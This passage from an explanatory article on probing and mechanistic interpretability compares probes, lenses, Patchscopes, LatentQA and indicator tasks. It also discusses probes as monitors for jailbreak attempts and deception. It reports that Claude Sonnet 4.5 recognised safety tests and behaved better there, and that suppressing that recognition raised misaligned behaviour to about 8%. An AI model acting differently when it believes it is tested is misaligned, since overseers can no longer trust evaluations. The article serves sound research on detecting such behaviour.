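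On jailbreak attempts collected from human testers, the probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate language-model classifier than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining the two classifiers. These results suggest that the activations contain information that the classifiers do not extract from the text. But the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, which is another reason to use it only for the first decision.

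### When a detector needs evidence of use

These error rates do not depend on whether the model uses the information the probe finds. In the earlier example of a network that records grammatical number but does not use it, a probe would still be a perfect detector of plural subjects. A detector's score only needs to correlate reliably with the thing it is meant to detect. A developer who wants to know whether a probe catches attacks on real traffic can measure its error rates on that traffic, which is a more direct test than intervening on the activations.

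Evidence that the model uses the direction a probe monitors is more valuable when the developer cannot collect data like the data the probe will face. Suppose a probe monitors a direction that the model partly relies on to decide whether to comply with a request. If a new kind of request leaves the activation along that direction unchanged, that part of the decision should stay the same too. If the probe instead monitors typical phrasing, nothing connects its score to what the model does, and the correlation can disappear without any change in the model's behaviour. Evidence of use is therefore a reason to expect better generalisation, but not a guarantee. The model may have other ways to reach the same output, so the developer still needs to test the probe on as many kinds of new data as possible.

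The same evidence matters when interpreting a score as the model's belief or intention. A probe for deception may respond to an instruction to lie, to a character's tone or to falsehoods that any reader could recognise, so it could give a high score even when the model believes what it is saying. To claim that a model is lying, a researcher therefore needs evidence from outside the probe of what the model believes, such as its answers when it has no reason to deceive. To claim that the probe has found that belief, the researcher also needs to show that intervening on the representation changes the model's answers, because the conditions for belief described earlier require the model's behaviour to depend on the representation.

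## Other uses of the word, and its place in mechanistic interpretability

Researchers also use "probe" for procedures that don't use activations, don't use a separate classifier, or don't keep the network fixed. Scores from these procedures can look like a trained probe's accuracy, but they support different claims.

### Fill-in-the-blank questions

In behavioural probing, a researcher gives a model inputs and examines only its outputs. A well-known example is LAMA, a set of tests that Petroni and colleagues published in 2019. They turned facts into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___", and measured how often a language model ranked the right word first. They trained nothing and used no activations, but still called LAMA a probe.

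A right answer to a prompt shows that the model can output the fact, but not where the network stores it. The answer may also be a guess, such as a birthplace based on the sound of a name. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the fact, because a different wording might have produced the right answer. A trained probe can recover information at a known layer even when the model answers wrongly, but its success may come partly from its own training examples. Li and colleagues' prompts for GPT-2 fall between these two methods, because the model gives the answer itself but with the help of a trained prefix.

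### Linear probing in computer vision

In computer vision, "linear probing" usually means scoring a pretrained network with a linear classifier. The researcher freezes the network, trains the classifier on its final activations to sort labelled images into classes, and reports the accuracy. The usual alternative is to fine-tune the whole network.

Researchers also use linear probing as a score, to find which of several networks provides the best activations for a new task. The training procedure is the same, but Alain and Bengio put probes on every layer to study how one network processes images. In scoring, the network and the probe form a new system whose answers depend on the activations by design. A high score therefore shows that the activations are useful to the probe, but not that the original network used the same information for its own training task, which may have involved no class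 labels.

Wieting and Kiela's warning about size applies here too, since a network with a longer final activation may score higher partly for that reason.

### Reading activations as words

Barez and colleagues describe several methods that translate activations into words. The simplest is the logit lens. It takes the matrix that a transformer's last step uses to score the next token, W_U, and applies it to an activation h from an earlier layer:

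scores = W_U h

Each row of the unembedding matrix W_U works like a linear probe for one token, except that its weights come from the model instead of from labelled examples. The logit lens applies W_U to earlier layers, assuming that they use the same format as the last one, but this assumption is often wrong. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a linear adjustment for each layer, but it trains the adjustment to match the model's final prediction, so it can miss intermediate steps in the computation.

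The Jacobian lens, from 2026, uses a matrix J that gives the average effect of a small change in h on the final activation. It multiplies h by J, rescales the result and applies W_U. The lens therefore comes closer than a trained probe to measuring what the network uses. In the earlier example of two small networks that no probe could tell apart, the same kind of calculation would give the coordinate b a weight of zero in the network whose output ignores b, and a weight above zero in the other. But because J is an average, the lens can miss a coordinate that raises a score in some contexts and lowers it in others. Barez and colleagues report that the method works best in the middle layers, about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also scores only single tokens, so it may show "photo" without revealing whether the concept is photoperiodism.

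Patchscopes, a method that Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the language model describe an activation itself. The steps are these:

1. Run the model on a text and store the activation of interest.
2. Give the model a second prompt that sets up a pattern of repetition, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?".
3. Replace the activation at the question mark with the stored one.
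4. Let the model continue. If the stored activation represents a country, for instance, the model may write the country's name.

This method requires no training, and the answer can be any text, so the researcher doesn't need to choose a list of labels in advance. Although it is a form of activation patching, it shows that the model can use the information when it processes the second prompt, which the researcher wrote to bring that information out. It doesn't test whether the model used the information when it processed the first text. The model also never learned to process activations moved between prompts, so its description may omit or distort some of the content.

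LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about activations. Each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. In one example, the activation comes from a model processing an instruction to reply with a sense of "triumphant hubris". The question asks how the assistant writes its responses, and the answer describes a tone of self-assured victory. Another language model writes the instructions, questions and answers, so the labels are only as reliable as that model.

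A reader of this kind is much more powerful than an MLP probe with a few hidden units, which makes the old worry about complex probes more serious. It may reconstruct the original text from the activation and work out the answer from that text. According to Barez and colleagues, recent studies found that this failure is severe and common in existing readers. Newer ones, such as Predictive Concept Decoders and Activation Oracles, are trained on more varied data so that they do not just memorise superficial links between activations and answers, but this does not stop them from reconstructing the text. A useful control would be to give a language model the original text without the activation and ask it the same questions. If it answers equally well, the reader's answers are weak evidence about what the network computed from the text.

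### Measures without training, and training as a measure

Some researchers avoid the problem of probe complexity by measuring activations without training a classifier. *Is Probing All You Need?* (Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty, 2023) calls such measurements "indicator tasks". In one experiment, the researchers erased gender from BERT's activations with RLACE, a linear method, and compared a linear probe with two indicators on words that are not explicitly about gender but that BERT associates with men or women, such as "engineer" and "lipstick".

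| Measure | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, accuracy | 99.95% | 48.7% |
| Difference in association with career and family words, effect size | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Correlation between a word's bias and that of its 100 nearest neighbours | 0.638 | 0.601 |

The probe's result suggests that erasure removed all of the bias, but both indicators still detect nearly all of it. Levy and colleagues conclude that indicators are generally superior to probes, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. RLACE removes only what a linear classifier can use, and the indicators can also detect other patterns. An MLP probe might have found the remaining bias too, as one did after Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from word vectors. The distinction between probes and indicators is also not entirely clear, since Levy and colleagues list Hewitt and Manning's structural probe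 as an indicator even though Hewitt and Manning trained its matrix on annotated syntax trees.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao and colleagues use "probe" for a procedure that changes the network itself. They train a language model on mathematical problems with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, but they assign the rewards at random, regardless of which answers are right. They want to determine the model's "reachability", meaning how far it can improve under fixed limits on its training.

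In one experiment, they took a version of OLMo 2 from the end of its general training and another that had trained on 5 billion more tokens from a more specialised mixture. They trained both on the same answers, which the earlier version had written, with the same random rewards. In the best of 16 runs, the earlier version improved from 2.5% to 9.5% accuracy, and the later one from 13.5% to 80.0%. However, a researcher needs the correct answers to know which run was best, and the average gains were only 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points.

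The prompt's content also mattered. When Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematical problem, the accuracy of a still later version on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They suggest that random rewards can strengthen useful behaviour that the prompt already brings out.

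This design addresses Hewitt and Liang's concern that a probe may learn a task from its labels, because the rewards contain no information about the right answers. But the training changes the network's weights, so the results can't be compared with a probe's accuracy on the original activations.

### What counts as mechanistic

Mechanistic interpretability is now the most common name for research on the internals of language models, and whether it includes probing depends on the definition. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 in work at OpenAI on image-recognition networks. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits, which are groups of connected units that carry out a computation, from methods that highlight the most influential pixels in an image. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic defined the goal as reverse-engineering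 a transformer's computations, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current meanings:

- The narrow technical meaning is research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network.
- The broad technical meaning is any research that describes a network's internals, including its activations.
- The narrow cultural meaning is research by a particular community, which grew up largely around concerns about AI safety.
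- The broad cultural meaning is all interpretability research on AI, especially on language models.

A probe result alone fits the broad technical meaning but not the narrow one, because it only shows that activations correlate with a property. The narrow cultural meaning hardly depends on the method. Saphra and Wiegreffe place Hupkes and colleagues in the older community of language-processing researchers, and Marks and Tegmark in the mechanistic one, although both groups trained linear probes and asked what the network computes. Because of this division, researchers in the newer community sometimes repeated work without knowing the earlier criticisms of it. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that linear probes and sparse autoencoders in recent work are open to many of those criticisms, including the lack of causal evidence.

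Some researchers keep the narrow meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" even when their own work has become broader. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses problems by how much solving them might help make advanced AI safe, and judges methods by measurable progress on specific tasks. It writes that this approach is not really mechanistic interpretability but "something broader", and that the name is unimportant. A summary of the paper recommends starting with the simplest methods, including prompting and probing, and developing new ones only if these fail.

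The team's main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in these tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This result was informative, although it didn't show step by step how the model recognises a test.

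Barez and colleagues would count an intervention like this as mechanistic. They require a study to examine the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on those internals. Their survey covers probing and mechanistic methods under separate headings, and they conclude that probing alone generally does not count as mechanistic interpretability. A probe becomes part of a mechanistic study when researchers use its direction to intervene. However, they also give a looser definition, in which mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. A probe that predicts misbehaviour from activations might satisfy that definition without any intervention.

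*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a higher standard for explanations. They must concern the network itself rather than a larger system built around it, refer to things that exist in the network, trace a continuous chain of causes, and be falsifiable. A probe shows only a statistical relation, meaning that knowing the activation changes the probability of the property. The paper also adopts Harding's three conditions for representation. A successful probe shows only that the activation meets the first, which is to carry information about the property.

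The table applies these definitions to three kinds of study. The last column assumes that an edit along the probe's direction changes the output as predicted.

| Definition | Fill-in-the-blank questions | Probe alone | Probe and intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | no | no | yes, if it identifies part of a mechanism |
| Broad technical | no | yes | yes |
| Narrow cultural | depends on the authors | depends on the authors | depends on the authors |
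| Broad cultural | yes | yes | yes |
| Barez and colleagues' two criteria | no | no | yes |
| *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* | no | no | not without the rest of the causal chain |

A reasonable argument for the broad meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" is that nobody can reverse-engineer a network without first inspecting its parts, and probes help find parts worth testing. But "mechanistic evidence" sounds like evidence of causes, so a reader may assume that researchers intervened on the network when they only trained a probe. The meaning has also changed over time. In a text from before 2024, a prediction that mechanistic interpretability will detect deception may refer to a reverse-engineered computation, while in a more recent text it may refer to a linear probe.

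### Definitions of a probe in recent papers

Recent papers mostly agree on how to train a probe but not on what its success means. Barez and colleagues take high accuracy as evidence that the information is present. Mao and colleagues write that researchers using the usual method take good performance as evidence that the model has learned something about the property. This is a stronger claim, because a network with random weights can preserve information from its input without having learned anything.

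In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) write that linear probes test whether a network represents information, "independent of whether the model uses this information for prediction". They trained a logistic regression on every layer, using the activation at the end of each reasoning step, and tested it on a held-out 20% of the data.

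On a task about nested brackets, Ye and colleagues found that probes on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct recovered the depth of nesting with 82.0% accuracy, but the model got none of the answers right when it wrote out its reasoning. They conclude that the model encodes the relevant structure but does not use it in the final step. By their own definition, the probe cannot establish that the structure goes unused. The model may use the depth and fail for another reason, such as an error in a different part of the task. The probe's labels also came from the reasoning steps, so if a step states the depth, the probe may only be recovering a number that the model has just processed.

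The title calls this evidence "mechanistic", but none of the study's main tests changes an activation. Ye and colleagues altered steps in the written reasoning, measured the effect on the model's answer, and compared activations before and after the change. Altering the text tests whether the written step causally affects the answer, but not whether the answer depends on the information that the probe recovers.

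### What a paper should specify

A paper can prevent most of this confusion by stating the following:

- What the researchers measured. If they used activations, they should give the model, layer and token. If they used only the model's answers, they should call the method behavioural.
- What they trained. This might be nothing, a separate classifier, a language model that reads activations, or the original network.
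- Where the labels came from, whether the network learned from the same labels, and whether the answer appears in the text it processed.
- What the score is for. A researcher may want to study a property inside the network, compare pretrained networks for a new task, or detect something on new data.
- Which claim the result supports, whether presence, extractability or use, and which baseline or intervention supports it.
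- What "mechanistic" means, if the paper uses the word.

Two or three sentences are often enough to report a probing result, as in this invented example: "We kept the language model's weights fixed and trained a logistic regression on its layer-20 activations at the last token of each of 2,000 statements, which people had labelled true or false. We tested it on 500 statements about other topics and compared it with a classifier that received only the words. We did not intervene on the activations, so we claim only that truth is easy to extract from this layer, not that the model uses it."
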